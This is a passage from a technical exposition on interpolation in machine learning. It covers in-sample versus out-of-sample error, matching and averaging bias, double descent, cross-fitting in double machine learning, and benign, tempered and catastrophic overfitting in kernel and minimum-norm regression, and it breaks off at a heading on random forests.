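One neighbour and the line make the same predictions at the training inputs, but between those inputs one neighbour has twice the line's error. In-sample error therefore cannot be used to choose between interpolating methods. It also ranks the two-neighbour average last, although that method is second best on new inputs. The line does best on new inputs partly because the true function is straight in this example.

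### Matching bias and averaging bias

Curth splits the bias of any smoother into two parts to explain why it behaves differently at new inputs. Let $\bar x=\sum_i s_i(x_0)x_i$ be the average of the training inputs, using the weights that the method puts on their labels. Then

$$f^*(x_0)-\sum_i s_i(x_0)f^*(x_i)=\underbrace{f^*(x_0)-f^*(\bar x)}_{\text{matching bias}}+\underbrace{f^*(\bar x)-\sum_i s_i(x_0)f^*(x_i)}_{\text{averaging bias}} .$$

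*Matching bias* arises when the average input differs from the input being predicted for. *Averaging bias* arises because the average of a curved function's values differs from its value at the average input, so it is zero when $f^*$ is linear. This distinction comes from causal inference, where researchers used a similar split to compare two ways of finding comparable untreated cases.

In the example with $f^*(x)=x$, all the bias is matching bias. If the true function is $f^*(x)=x^2$ instead, with the same training inputs and noise, the three methods have these errors at 0.4:

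| Method | Average input $\bar x$ | Matching bias | Averaging bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Two neighbours | 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.24 |
| Line through both points | 0.4 | 0 | −0.24 | 0.19 |

Averaging two neighbours now gives more bias than using one, because averaging across a curve adds more bias than the better match removes. The total error is still lower because the variance is half as large. At a training input, one neighbour has neither kind of bias, so adding neighbours can only increase the bias. At a new input, the first few extra neighbours may reduce matching bias by more than they add in averaging bias.

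### Nearest neighbours in simulation

Curth tested this with *k*-nearest neighbours on a standard artificial function of five features,

$$f^*(x)=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)^2+10x_4+x_5,$$

with each feature drawn evenly from 0 to 1. There were 100 training points, another 100 test points and noise with $\sigma=5$. At the training inputs, the textbook account held: bias rose steadily with $k$, variance fell, and the error was U-shaped. At the new inputs, variance fell in the same way, but bias was itself U-shaped, and lowest at an intermediate $k$. The most complex method, $k=1$, was therefore worse on both counts than some simpler ones.

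The contrast was sharper when the noise was removed. Without noise, $k=1$ had zero error at the training inputs, but intermediate values of $k$ still predicted best at new inputs, so the U-shaped error curve came from bias alone. For $k$ between 1 and 10, values with lower bias also had lower variance, so there was no tradeoff in that range.

The distances between points explain the size of the effect. With 100 points scattered evenly in five dimensions, a ball must have a radius of about 0.29 to hold one point on average. That is large when each feature runs only from 0 to 1, so the nearest neighbour is often a poor match. Curth found that matching bias was far larger than averaging bias, both for this function and for a linear one with ten correlated features.

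This result comes from one method on two artificial functions, and part of it depends on how bias is defined. Curth holds the training inputs fixed when measuring bias, so the mismatch between a new input and its nearest neighbour counts as bias. If the inputs are redrawn too, much of this mismatch counts as variance. Geman and colleagues redrew them, which may be why their estimates of bias rose with $k$ even at new inputs. The definition does not affect the total error, so copying the nearest label was still not the best way to predict at new inputs when there was no noise.

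### Double descent on one target only

Curth also ran a linear regression with 100 training examples and a growing number of features. The label was the sum of the first 50 features divided by $\sqrt{50}$, plus noise with $\sigma=0.5$, so any later features were irrelevant. Out-of-sample error showed double descent. In-sample error followed a U-shaped curve up to 100 features and then stayed flat, as the proof implies.

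Standard formulas give the expected curves if the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Both columns below include the noise in the new label.

| Features | In-sample error | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0.48 | 2.75 |
| 110 | 0.50 | 3.12 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.18 |

Going from 50 features to 90 raises the error at the training inputs by about a quarter, but multiplies the error at new inputs by more than five. Someone who looked only at in-sample error would see it rise only mildly with too many features, and would see no peak.

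Fitting the training data perfectly is still harmful in this case, despite the second descent at new inputs. The interpolating model does best at around 200 features, where its error is 1.00, twice the error of the model with the 50 relevant features. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.25. Double descent can occur without benign interpolation, though both require new inputs.

### What new inputs add to bias and variance

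Rosset and Tibshirani had already separated the two targets term by term. Let $B$ and $V$ be the squared bias and variance at the training inputs. The error at a new input is then

$$\mathrm{ERR}_{\text{out}}=\sigma^2+B+V+B^+ +V^+ ,$$

where $B^+$, the *excess bias*, and $V^+$, the *excess variance*, are the amounts by which bias and variance at new inputs exceed those at the training inputs. They proved that for least squares with fewer coefficients than observations, neither term is ever negative. Out-of-sample error is therefore at least as large as in-sample error. When the inputs are normally distributed,

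$$V^+=\frac{\sigma^2p}{n}\cdot\frac{p+1}{n-p-1},$$

whatever the correlations between the variables and whether or not the true function is linear.

In the regression with 90 features, the in-sample variance is $0.25\times0.9=0.225$, and the excess variance is $0.225\times91/9=2.275$. In-sample error therefore leaves out nearly all of the rise towards the peak. The excess variance is larger still when the inputs have more extreme values. In simulations with a long-tailed distribution, Rosset and Tibshirani found that $V^+$ was well above the value from the formula.

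The formula also gives a version of Mallows' $C_p$ for new inputs, which adds $V^+$ to the usual score. In the earlier example with three models, this raises the 20-coefficient model's score from 1.20 to 1.25 and barely changes the other two, so the choice of model stays the same.

The corrected score is accurate only if the linear model is right. If it is wrong, $B^+$ also matters, and training error doesn't directly measure it. In simulations where the true function was not linear, the corrected score's squared error in estimating prediction error was up to ten times that of leave-one-out cross-validation. When the linear model was right, the corrected score was much more accurate than cross-validation.

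Prediction can also be easier at new inputs than at training inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that $V^+$ is negative for ridge regression with a heavy enough penalty. When $\lambda$ is very large, the prediction is approximately $x_0^\top X^\top y/\lambda$, so each label's weight is proportional to the inner product of $x_0$ and that label's input. At a training input, one of these products is the input with itself, which is positive and usually the largest, so the prediction relies on the point's own label and takes in its noise. At a new input there is no such term. In a simulation with 100 variables, 300 observations and no signal, the variance at new inputs fell to about 75% of the variance at training inputs as the penalty grew.

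The same effect, taken to its limit, makes benign interpolation possible. An interpolating model has $B=0$ and $V=\sigma^2$, so its excess error at a new input is $\sigma^2+B^+ +V^+$. This is small only if $V^+$ is close to $-\sigma^2$ and $B^+$ is close to zero, which means the variance must nearly disappear away from the training points without the bias growing in its place. Patil and colleagues describe the ideal case, in which excess error goes to zero at new inputs as the data grow but stays at $\sigma^2$ at the training inputs.

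The regression with 1,000 features meets only the variance half of this condition. Its excess variance is about $-0.22$, close to the $-0.25$ needed, but its excess bias is 0.9. One nearest neighbour fails the variance half. Rosset and Tibshirani note that *k*-nearest neighbours has $V^+=0$ for every $k$, because it averages the same number of labels everywhere. With $k=1$, its variance is therefore $\sigma^2$ at every input, so it cannot interpolate noise harmlessly under squared error.

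### Where training inputs come back

Most uses of machine learning require predictions at new inputs, but some require them at the training inputs, and the $2\sigma^2$ result applies directly to those. Curth and colleagues give agricultural experiments and image denoising as examples. In denoising, the input is a pixel's position, the label is its noisy brightness, and the aim is to recover the true brightness at that position. A model that fits the labels perfectly returns the noisy picture unchanged.

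A well-designed experiment may limit the damage from fitting noise by repeating inputs. If a field trial uses the same dose of fertiliser on four plots, the four yields will differ, and no function of the dose can fit them all. The function with the lowest training error predicts their average, which has variance $\sigma^2/4$. The risk is greatest when an input appears only once in the training data and the model must later predict at that same input.

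Coarse patient records can produce this pattern. A database with 20 yes-or-no fields per patient allows about a million combinations. A flexible model will average the outcomes of patients who share a common combination, but if only one patient has a combination, it will copy that patient's outcome. The noise $\sigma^2$ includes the effects of everything the fields leave out, so it may be large.

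A mixture of old and new inputs is easy to cost. If a share $\rho$ of future cases falls on inputs that appeared once in training, the excess error of an interpolating model is

$$\rho\,\sigma^2+(1-\rho)\,E_{\text{new}},$$

where $E_{\text{new}}$ is its excess error at new inputs. Take $\sigma^2=1$ and $E_{\text{new}}=0.05$, and compare a restricted model with an excess error of 0.10 everywhere. The interpolating model is better if all cases are new. It loses its advantage once about 5% of them are repeats.

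### Causal estimation and sample splitting

Causal estimation also reuses the training inputs, as a step in a longer calculation. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, show what goes wrong and how to prevent it. In their leading example, the outcome $Y$ depends on a treatment $D$ and on the patient's characteristics $X$:

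$$Y=\theta D+g(X)+U,\qquad D=m(X)+V .$$

The terms $U$ and $V$ are noise, and the aim is to estimate $\theta$, the effect of the treatment. Flexible methods supply estimates $\hat g$ and $\hat m$. The analyst then computes $\hat V_i=D_i-\hat m(X_i)$, the part of each patient's treatment that the characteristics do not predict, and estimates the effect as

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\hat V_i\,\big(Y_i-\hat g(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i\hat V_iD_i}.$$

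If $\hat g$ reproduces every outcome in the sample, each term in the numerator is zero, so the estimated effect is zero however well the treatment works.

Much milder overfitting also does harm. Suppose that $\hat g$ is correct except that it absorbs a share $c$ of each patient's deviation, so that $\hat g(X_i)=g(X_i)+c\,(Y_i-g(X_i))$. Then $Y_i-\hat g(X_i)$ shrinks by the factor $1-c$, and so does the estimated effect. Chernozhukov and colleagues set $c=N^{-(1/2-\epsilon)}$ for a small positive $\epsilon$, so $c$ falls as the sample size $N$ grows. This $\hat g$ is an excellent predictor and improves almost as fast as theory allows, but the standard error of $\hat\theta$ shrinks faster than $c$. With $N=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=1/4$, $c$ is 0.1. If the true effect is 1 and both noise terms have variance 1, the estimate is about 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.01, so it is about ten standard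 errors from the truth.

The remedy is to fit $\hat g$ and $\hat m$ on one half of the sample and compute $\hat\theta$ on the other. The prediction errors are then independent of the noise in the second half's patients, so the effect of these errors averages out. *Cross-fitting* also swaps the halves and averages the two estimates, which makes use of all the data. In a simulation with the contrived $\hat g$, estimates that used the full sample for both steps were clearly biased, and cross-fitting removed the bias without increasing their spread.

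Cross-fitting has each model predict only for patients it has not seen, rather than restricting how closely it fits its training data. A model that interpolates its own half of the data may still predict well for the other half. Older theory instead required $\hat g$ to come from a class of functions of limited complexity. According to *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022), a review of the field, splitting makes such limits unnecessary, and the idea of splitting goes back nearly half a century.

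The gain from splitting can be large. Chernozhukov and colleagues cite a method that selects relevant variables from a long list. Without splitting, its guarantee requires the square of the number of relevant variables to be much smaller than the sample size. With splitting, only the number itself has to be much smaller than the sample size. For 10,000 observations, that means far fewer than 100 relevant variables without splitting and far fewer than 10,000 with it.

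Restricting fit with a penalty biases $\hat g$, and the bias carries over into the estimated effect. Using $\hat V_i$ in place of the raw treatment reduces this problem, because the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in $\hat g$ and $\hat m$, so errors of 0.1 in each contribute about 0.01. Analysts need both this adjustment and cross-fitting. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which adjusting for the treatment model without cross-fitting often gave unreliable results, and cross-fitting without the adjustment brought little benefit.

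The advice to split the sample therefore holds whatever one concludes about benign interpolation. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (2017) warns that analysts using forests or boosting may not notice the problem if they don't split.

### Does the target explain the textbooks?

Curth also argues that statisticians did not report double descent partly because they mostly studied in-sample error, where it cannot occur. Some of the evidence for this is good. Mallows' $C_p$ and the classical degrees of freedom are in-sample quantities, and Hastie and Tibshirani's 1990 book on smoothers explains the tradeoff by comparing bias and variance at the training inputs. Giving every perfect fit the same score is correct when the target is in-sample error.

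The objection is that much of the advice to restrict fit was already about prediction at new inputs. Neal defines bias and variance for predictions at an unseen input. He notes that learning theory also predicted a U-shaped error curve, and its uniform convergence bounds concern new examples. Geman and colleagues tested their networks on unseen digits. Even within statistics, Rosset and Tibshirani trace penalties for random inputs to work by Charles Stein in 1960 and John Tukey in 1967. All these researchers were studying prediction at new inputs, and many still recommended keeping models simple.

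Learning theory had a different reason for its advice: a simple class of models provides a guarantee. A model without that guarantee may still predict well, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, but statisticians commonly took the lack of a guarantee to mean that it would predict badly. That mistake had nothing to do with whether one predicts at the training inputs or at new inputs.

Another part of the explanation may be that the two targets were usually close, so people could use in-sample error as a stand-in for out-of-sample error. For smooth functions in low dimensions, Rosset and Tibshirani expect the gap between the two errors to be small, no larger in order of magnitude than the excess error itself. That argument relies on models from a class of limited complexity, so it fails for the flexible interpolating models now in use. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned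 Feature Geometry* (2026) also states that guarantees for fixed inputs do not in general hold for random ones, or vice versa, without further assumptions.

The early sightings of double descent that Loog and colleagues collected came from researchers who studied how well classifiers perform on new cases. Studying the right target let them see the peak and the second descent, as Curth's account predicts, but it did not lead most of the field to change its advice for another two decades.

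Curth also concludes that double descent and the classical tradeoff do not really contradict each other, because they appear in different settings. That is right for in-sample error but too strong as a general claim. In Curth's simulation, the U-shaped error curve for nearest neighbours was more pronounced at new inputs than at the training inputs. Some methods that fit the training data perfectly predict badly at new inputs and others predict well, and the choice between predicting at training inputs or at new inputs does not explain the difference.

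## When perfect fit is harmless in linear and kernel regression

At new inputs, an interpolating method predicts well or badly depending on what it does between its training points. The harmless case is easiest to see in a curve built from two parts. Let $\hat f_0$ be a good smooth estimate of the true function. Add a correction $\Delta$ that equals $y_i-\hat f_0(x_i)$ at each training input and drops to zero a short distance away:

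$$\hat f(x)=\hat f_0(x)+\Delta(x).$$

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, point out that any estimator can be made to pass through every noisy label by adding a spike at each training input, and that the spikes can be narrow enough to add very little error at new inputs. Suppose there are 100 training inputs between 0 and 1, and each spike is a triangle that reaches zero at a distance of 0.0005. The spikes then cover a tenth of the interval. The mean square of a triangle is a third of its squared height, and the squared heights average about the noise variance $\sigma^2$, so together the spikes add about $\sigma^2/30$ to the error at new inputs. Making them a tenth as wide would reduce this to about $\sigma^2/300$.

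Like every perfect fit, such a curve has an excess error of $\sigma^2$ at the training inputs, but it has almost none elsewhere. The spikes don't improve prediction, so there is no reason to add them on purpose. The practical question is which ordinary methods produce spikes this narrow anyway.

### Averages that pass through every label

Kernel regression, the distance-weighted average that Geman and colleagues tested, gives training label $i$ the weight

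$$s_i(x)=\frac{K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)}{\sum_j K\big((x-x_j)/h\big)} .$$

The function $K$ decreases with distance, and the *bandwidth* $h$ sets how far the average reaches. If $K$ is a bell curve, the prediction at a training input mixes in the neighbours' labels, so the method does not interpolate. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, used a *singular* kernel instead, meaning one that becomes infinite at distance zero:

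$$K(u)=\|u\|^{-a}\ \text{ for }\|u\|\le 1,\qquad K(u)=0\ \text{ otherwise},\qquad 0<a<d/2,$$

where $d$ is the number of input variables. As $x$ approaches a training input, the weight on that input's own label approaches one. The method therefore interpolates at every bandwidth.

Suppose the true function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved that the squared bias is then at most $L^2h^2$ and the variance at most a constant times $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. As in the textbook tradeoff, widening the bandwidth $h$ raises the first bound and lowers the second. Training error is zero at every bandwidth, so it can't be used to tell whether the bandwidth is too wide or too narrow. Setting $h=n^{-1/(2+d)}$ balances the two bounds and makes the error shrink like $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, the best rate that any method can guarantee for all such functions. With 1,000 observations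 of one variable spread evenly from 0 to 1, this bandwidth is 0.1, and each prediction is a weighted average of about 200 neighbours.

The limit on $a$ keeps the spikes narrow. Variance depends on the squared weights, and the average of $\|u\|^{-2a}$ over a ball is finite only if $2a<d$. For evenly spread inputs and many neighbours, a short calculation gives the price of interpolating. The variance is

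$$\frac{(d-a)^2}{d\,(d-2a)}$$

times that of a plain average over the same neighbours. With $a=0.25$ the factor is 1.13 for one variable and 1.001 for ten.

In 1998, Devroye and colleagues proved that an older version, which uses $K(u)=\|u\|^{-d}$ with no cut-off or bandwidth, is consistent, but they did not prove a rate. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) treats the exponent as a setting that controls how local the average is. The number of training points in a thin shell at distance $r$ grows like $r^{d-1}$, so with exponent $d$ the points between $r$ and $2r$ get about the same total weight whatever $r$ is. A larger exponent leaves a fixed share of the weight on the nearest few points, so their noise never averages out. A smaller exponent lets distant points dominate, which biases the prediction no matter how much data there is. Even with exponent $d$,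 the variance falls only about as fast as $\sigma^2/\ln n$, which is still $0.07\sigma^2$ at a million observations.

### Where minimum-norm regression puts the noise

Minimum-norm least squares has no bandwidth to set. Whether it produces narrow spikes depends on how the inputs vary. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal components. Call the first $k$ directions strong and the rest weak, and split each input into a strong part $u$ and a weak part $w$. The matrix that the minimum-norm solution inverts splits in the same way:

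$$XX^\top=UU^\top+WW^\top .$$

Each diagonal entry of $WW^\top$ is the squared length of one training point's weak part. With many weak directions of similar variance, all these entries are close to the total weak variance $T=\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i$. The other entries are inner products between the weak parts of two different points. They average zero and have a typical size of only $\sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}$. So $WW^\top$ is approximately $T$ times the identity matrix, and the prediction at a new input $x_0=(u_0,w_0)$ becomes

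$$\hat f(x_0)\approx \underbrace{u_0^\top U^\top(UU^\top+T I)^{-1}y}_{\text{smooth part}}+\underbrace{w_0^\top W^\top(UU^\top+T I)^{-1}y}_{\text{spikes}} .$$

The smooth part is ridge regression on the strong directions with penalty $T$. This penalty comes from the weak variables, not from the analyst, an effect Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call *self-induced regularisation*. At a training input, the inner product of $w_0$ with itself is about $T$, and the spike term adds back exactly what the ridge fit missed. At a new input, $w_0$ is nearly perpendicular to the weak part of every training point, so the spike term almost vanishes.

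Its size at a new input follows directly. The spike term gives label $i$ a weight of at most about $w_0^\top w_i/T$, whose mean square is $\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2/T^2$. Summing over the $n$ labels gives a variance of $\sigma^2$ times

$$\frac{n\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2} .$$

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, made this argument exact. They define two *effective ranks*, which count the weak directions in slightly different ways:

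$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2} .$$

If there are $m$ weak directions with equal variance, both ranks equal $m$. If one direction dominates the rest, both are close to 1. Now let $k$ be the smallest number for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b>1$ is a constant. Provided that this $k$ is below some fixed fraction of $n$, the excess error due to noise is

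$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\Big)$$

up to constant factors, and the theorem gives both an upper and a lower bound of this form. If no small enough $k$ exists, the excess error is at least a constant fraction of $\sigma^2$. The term $k/n$ is the usual variance of least squares with $k$ coefficients, and $n/R_k$ comes from the spikes. The proof assumes that the inputs have independent components along the principal directions and no heavy tails.

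Suppose there are $n=1{,}000$ observations, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001 each. The weak variances add up to 10, so $r_0=20$ and $r_9=11$, far below $n$, while $r_{10}=100{,}000$. So $k=10$, and the noise adds about $\sigma^2(0.01+0.01)=0.02\sigma^2$ to the test error. With 2,000 weak directions, the same expression gives $\sigma^2(0.01+0.5)$, about half the noise variance.

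| Weak directions | $k/n+n/R_k$ | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from a sharper formula, like the one Hastie and colleagues derived for ridgeless regression. With 2,000 weak directions, the true loss is about twice the estimate, which was only accurate up to constant factors. The value of $b$ is also unknown, so 2,000 directions may fall short of the threshold $bn$. In that case the theorem still implies a loss of at least a constant fraction of $\sigma^2$. A model with twice as many parameters as observations can interpolate, but it has too few spare directions to fit the noise harmlessly.

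### What the inputs must look like

The same theorem shows that the self-induced penalty also shrinks the signal, multiplying each strong coefficient by $n\lambda_i/(n\lambda_i+T)$. With 100,000 weak directions in the example, $T=10$ and each strong coefficient shrinks by 1%, which adds an error of about 0.01% of the signal variance. If each weak direction had a variance of 0.01 instead, $T$ would be 1,000. The strong coefficients would shrink by half, adding an error of a quarter of the signal variance, although the noise would still have little effect. Any part of the true function that depends on the weak directions is lost almost entirely. For perfect fit to be harmless, the weak directions must therefore be numerous, have a small total variance and be nearly irrelevant to the label.

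These demands are hard to meet together when the number of directions is infinite. Suppose the variances follow a power law, $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$. The sum of the terms after the $k$th is about $k^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha-1)$, so $r_k\approx k/(\alpha-1)$. Then $r_k$ reaches $bn$ only when $k\approx(\alpha-1)bn$, a fixed share of $n$, so the term $k/n$ never shrinks. Bartlett and colleagues proved that for variances of the form $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, interpolation is benign only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$, which means the variances fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite.

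Finite but very large dimensions are more forgiving. Bartlett and colleagues took variances that fall exponentially and added the same small amount $\epsilon$ to each of $p$ directions, as a little random measurement error in every input would do. Interpolation is then benign exactly when $p$ grows faster than $n$ and the total added variance $p\epsilon$ is small compared with $n$, though not exponentially small. Their bound on the whole excess error is, up to constants,

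$$\frac{p\epsilon+1}{n}+\frac{\ln\big(n/(p\epsilon)\big)}{n}+\frac{n}{p} .$$

With $n=1{,}000$, $p=100{,}000$ and $p\epsilon=10$, this comes to about 0.026. The logarithm appears because a smaller total added variance, $p\epsilon$, leaves more of the directions with exponentially falling variances above the level of the added variance, and the method must estimate each of those directions.

The Legendre polynomials that Lavie and colleagues fitted are a borderline case. Their features have variances that fall like $1/i$ up to the highest degree $p$. If we treat these features as independent, which they are not, the effective ranks give an error from noise proportional to $1/\ln(p/n)$. With 20 observations and 1,000 polynomials, this error is 0.26 times a constant, and halving it would take about 50,000 polynomials. Lavie and colleagues call this fit benign, which is consistent with the plotted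 curve, but the error from noise falls very slowly as the model grows.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

When a theorem lets the dimension grow with the sample size, the problem changes as data are added. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) keep the problem fixed and let the sample size go to infinity. They call a method benign if its test error falls to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, tempered if the error settles at a finite value above $\sigma^2$, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. In classification, a catastrophic method does no better than random guessing. The definitions also apply to methods that do not interpolate.

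The one-nearest-neighbour rule is the standard tempered example. As the data grow, the nearest training point gets arbitrarily close to the new input, so the bias disappears, but the variance of $\sigma^2$ remains as excess error. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines does somewhat better. A new input lies a random fraction $t$ of the way between two training points, whose labels get weights $1-t$ and $t$. The average of $(1-t)^2+t^2$ is $2/3$, so the excess error tends to $2\sigma^2/3$.

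For kernel machines, the class depends on the kernel's *eigenvalues*. A kernel machine is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on features that the kernel defines, and the eigenvalues are the variances of those features. Mallinar and colleagues found that when the eigenvalues decay as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the test error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, so the excess error is $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. Slower decay is benign and much faster decay is catastrophic. Their boundary for the benign class agrees with that of Bartlett and colleagues, but they also found that power-law decay, though not benign, increases the error by only a limited amount.

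| Method | Class | Excess error as the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Average with a singular kernel | Benign | 0 |
| Kernel machine with a fixed ridge penalty (does not interpolate) | Benign | 0 |
| Straight lines between neighbouring points, one variable | Tempered | $2\sigma^2/3$ |
| One nearest neighbour | Tempered | $\sigma^2$ |
| Interpolation with the Laplace kernel, $d$ variables | Tempered | About $\sigma^2/d$ |
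| Interpolation with the Gaussian kernel | Catastrophic | No limit |

The eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel fall like $i^{-(d+1)/d}$, which gives the excess error of $\sigma^2/d$. Those of the Gaussian kernel, $K(x,z)=e^{-\|x-z\|^2/s^2}$, fall faster than any power. Functions built from the Gaussian kernel are extremely smooth, so they cannot form a narrow spike and have to swing widely to pass through noisy labels.

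These limits rest on an approximate formula from statistical physics, which treats the kernel's features as Gaussian variables. With a single input variable and dense data, the Laplace kernel draws nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, so the true excess error is $2\sigma^2/3$, whereas the formula gives $\sigma^2$. The formula therefore gets the class of overfitting right but overestimates the excess error by half. Mallinar and colleagues say that the Gaussian assumption needs checking for each kernel.

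In simulations with inputs on a sphere and pure-noise labels, all three behaviours appeared as predicted. The error of the Gaussian kernel without a penalty diverged, but with more input dimensions it was lower and began to diverge at larger sample sizes. A method in the catastrophic class can therefore do well at the sample sizes available in practice. Errors within the tempered class also vary widely. Laplace interpolation with 100 variables adds error equal to about 1% of the noise variance, which few users would notice, while one nearest neighbour adds error equal to all of it.

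### Why ordinary kernels need many dimensions

Singular-kernel averages can interpolate harmlessly with any number of variables, but interpolation with the Laplace kernel is harmless only in high dimensions. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that, for any fixed odd number of variables $d$, the excess error stays above a positive constant with probability close to one, however large the sample. The result holds for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data, and they expect it to hold for even $d$ too.

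Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin compare the minimum-norm curve in one variable to a rope hanging from nails, with one nail at each training input, at the height of its label. If the kernel is wide, the rope runs straight from nail to nail, so the noise in each label affects the curve all the way to the next nail. If the kernel is very narrow, the rope drops to zero right beside each nail. The spikes are then narrow, but between them the curve stays near zero whatever the true function is.

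The proof uses the same two cases. When the width is larger than roughly the spacing between points, the curve is too smooth to drop the noise it fitted at one point before it reaches the next. When the width is much smaller than the spacing, the curve is too small overall to match the true function. The two ranges overlap, so every width has at least one of these problems. A singular-kernel average avoids both because its infinite peak produces the spikes while its bandwidth separately controls the smoothing.

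Extra dimensions help because they put more space between the points. With 1,000 points in a $d$-dimensional unit cube, the typical spacing is about $1{,}000^{-1/d}$, which is 0.001 for one variable and 0.5 for ten. With many variables, a spike that reaches halfway to the nearest neighbour can therefore be gentle and still fill only about $2^{-d}$ of the space around its point. Simplicial interpolation worked for the same geometric reason, though Belkin notes that it, too, is inconsistent for any fixed number of variables.

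When $d$ grows along with $n$, one can calculate the cost of noise for a broad set of kernels. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin consider kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs, with independent input variables. Such a kernel contains polynomial features of every degree, and there are about $d^j$ features of degree $j$. If the sample size lies between $d^j$ and $d^{j+1}$, the variance is at most a constant times

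$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{d^{\,j}}{n}+\frac{n}{d^{\,j+1}}\Big) .$$

This is the effective-rank formula again, with features up to degree $j$ as the strong directions and those of degree $j+1$ absorbing the noise. With $d=100$ variables, the bracket is 0.2 at $n=1{,}000$, because the linear features are few enough to estimate and the roughly 10,000 quadratic features are numerous enough to absorb the noise. It rises to about 1 at $n=10{,}000$, where there are about as many quadratic features as observations, and falls back to 0.2 at $n=100{,}000$, where the cubic features absorb the noise. The extra error from interpolating can therefore rise and fall several times as the data grow.

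The conditions that let a kernel model fit noise harmlessly also make it harder to learn the signal. When the input dimension $d$ and the number of observations $n$ are about equal, the kernel matrix is approximately that of a linear model plus a multiple of the identity. This multiple comes from the kernel's curvature and acts as an additional, implicit ridge penalty. The interpolating solution therefore predicts like ridge regression on the original inputs and misses every nonlinear part of the true function. Noise does little harm here, but there are too few observations for the model to learn curves, even though it can represent them.

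### Adding spikes to a kernel

If ordinary kernels fail in few dimensions because they have only one width, a kernel with two widths should succeed. Haas and colleagues studied such kernels in 2023. Take a smooth kernel $K_s$ and add a small multiple $\rho$ of a very narrow one, $K_n$, with $K_n(x,x)=1$:

$$K(x,z)=K_s(x,z)+\rho\,K_n(x,z) .$$

If $K_n$ is much narrower than the gaps between the training inputs, it contributes only to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which becomes $K_s(X,X)+\rho I$. At a new input away from the training points, $K_n$ contributes nothing, so the prediction is

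$$\hat f(x_0)=K_s(x_0,X)\,\big(K_s(X,X)+\rho I\big)^{-1}y .$$

This is exactly the prediction of ridge regression with the smooth kernel and penalty $\rho$. At a training input, the narrow kernel adds the residual, so the function returns the label. The algebra is the same as for the weak directions in linear regression, except that here the analyst adds the component that fits the noise.

A kernel machine with a fixed positive penalty is consistent for functions that its kernel can represent (see the table of classes). The spiked kernel therefore interpolates benignly even for a single variable, if the spikes narrow quickly enough as the sample grows. This doesn't contradict Rakhlin and Zhai, whose theorem covers kernels with a single width. The Laplace kernel doesn't interpolate benignly because of its smoothness relative to the spacing of the points, and adding dimensions is only one way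 to change that ratio.

The construction also shows that we can infer little about generalisation from zero training error. Between its spikes, this interpolating method makes the same predictions as a method with restricted fit, so $\rho$ still has to suit the noise level. If $\rho$ is too small, the smooth part bends towards the noisy labels, and the narrow spikes cannot correct this.

### Other ways to choose among perfect fits

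The results above for minimum-norm regression and interpolating kernel machines assume that the method picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent from zero does this in linear regression, but other training procedures favour different solutions. For example, AdaBoost, a standard boosting method for classification, tends towards solutions with a small sum of absolute coefficients.

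The choice of which measure of coefficient size to minimise affects how the fitted noise is distributed across the coefficients. In the earlier example with one training point, $x=(1,2)$ and $y=5$, minimising the sum of squares gives the coefficients $(1,2)$, minimising the sum of absolute values gives $(0,2.5)$, and minimising the maximum gives $(5/3,5/3)$. For the noise to be harmless, it must be spread thinly over many weak directions. Minimising the sum of absolute values works against this because it favours a few large coefficients.

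*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the effective-rank conditions to any such measure of size, or *norm*. Part of the argument bounds how much larger the coefficients must be to fit the noise. For the sum of squares, the extra length is about $\sigma\sqrt{n/T}$, where $T$ is again the total weak variance. In the example with 100,000 weak directions this is $10\sigma$. With only 2,000 directions of the same variance it is about $71\sigma$, because fewer directions are available to fit the same noise. For a general norm, two different effective ranks must be large, though for the sum of squares one of these conditions implies the other.

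The newest extension, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026), covers inputs that need not be Gaussian and norms that add up the $p$th powers of the coefficients, for any fixed $p$ above 1. It also shows that interpolation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients can be benign under one kind of distribution but not another. A condition proved for Gaussian inputs may therefore fail on real data, even with the same variances and number of observations.

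## How random forests fit training data perfectly and still predict well

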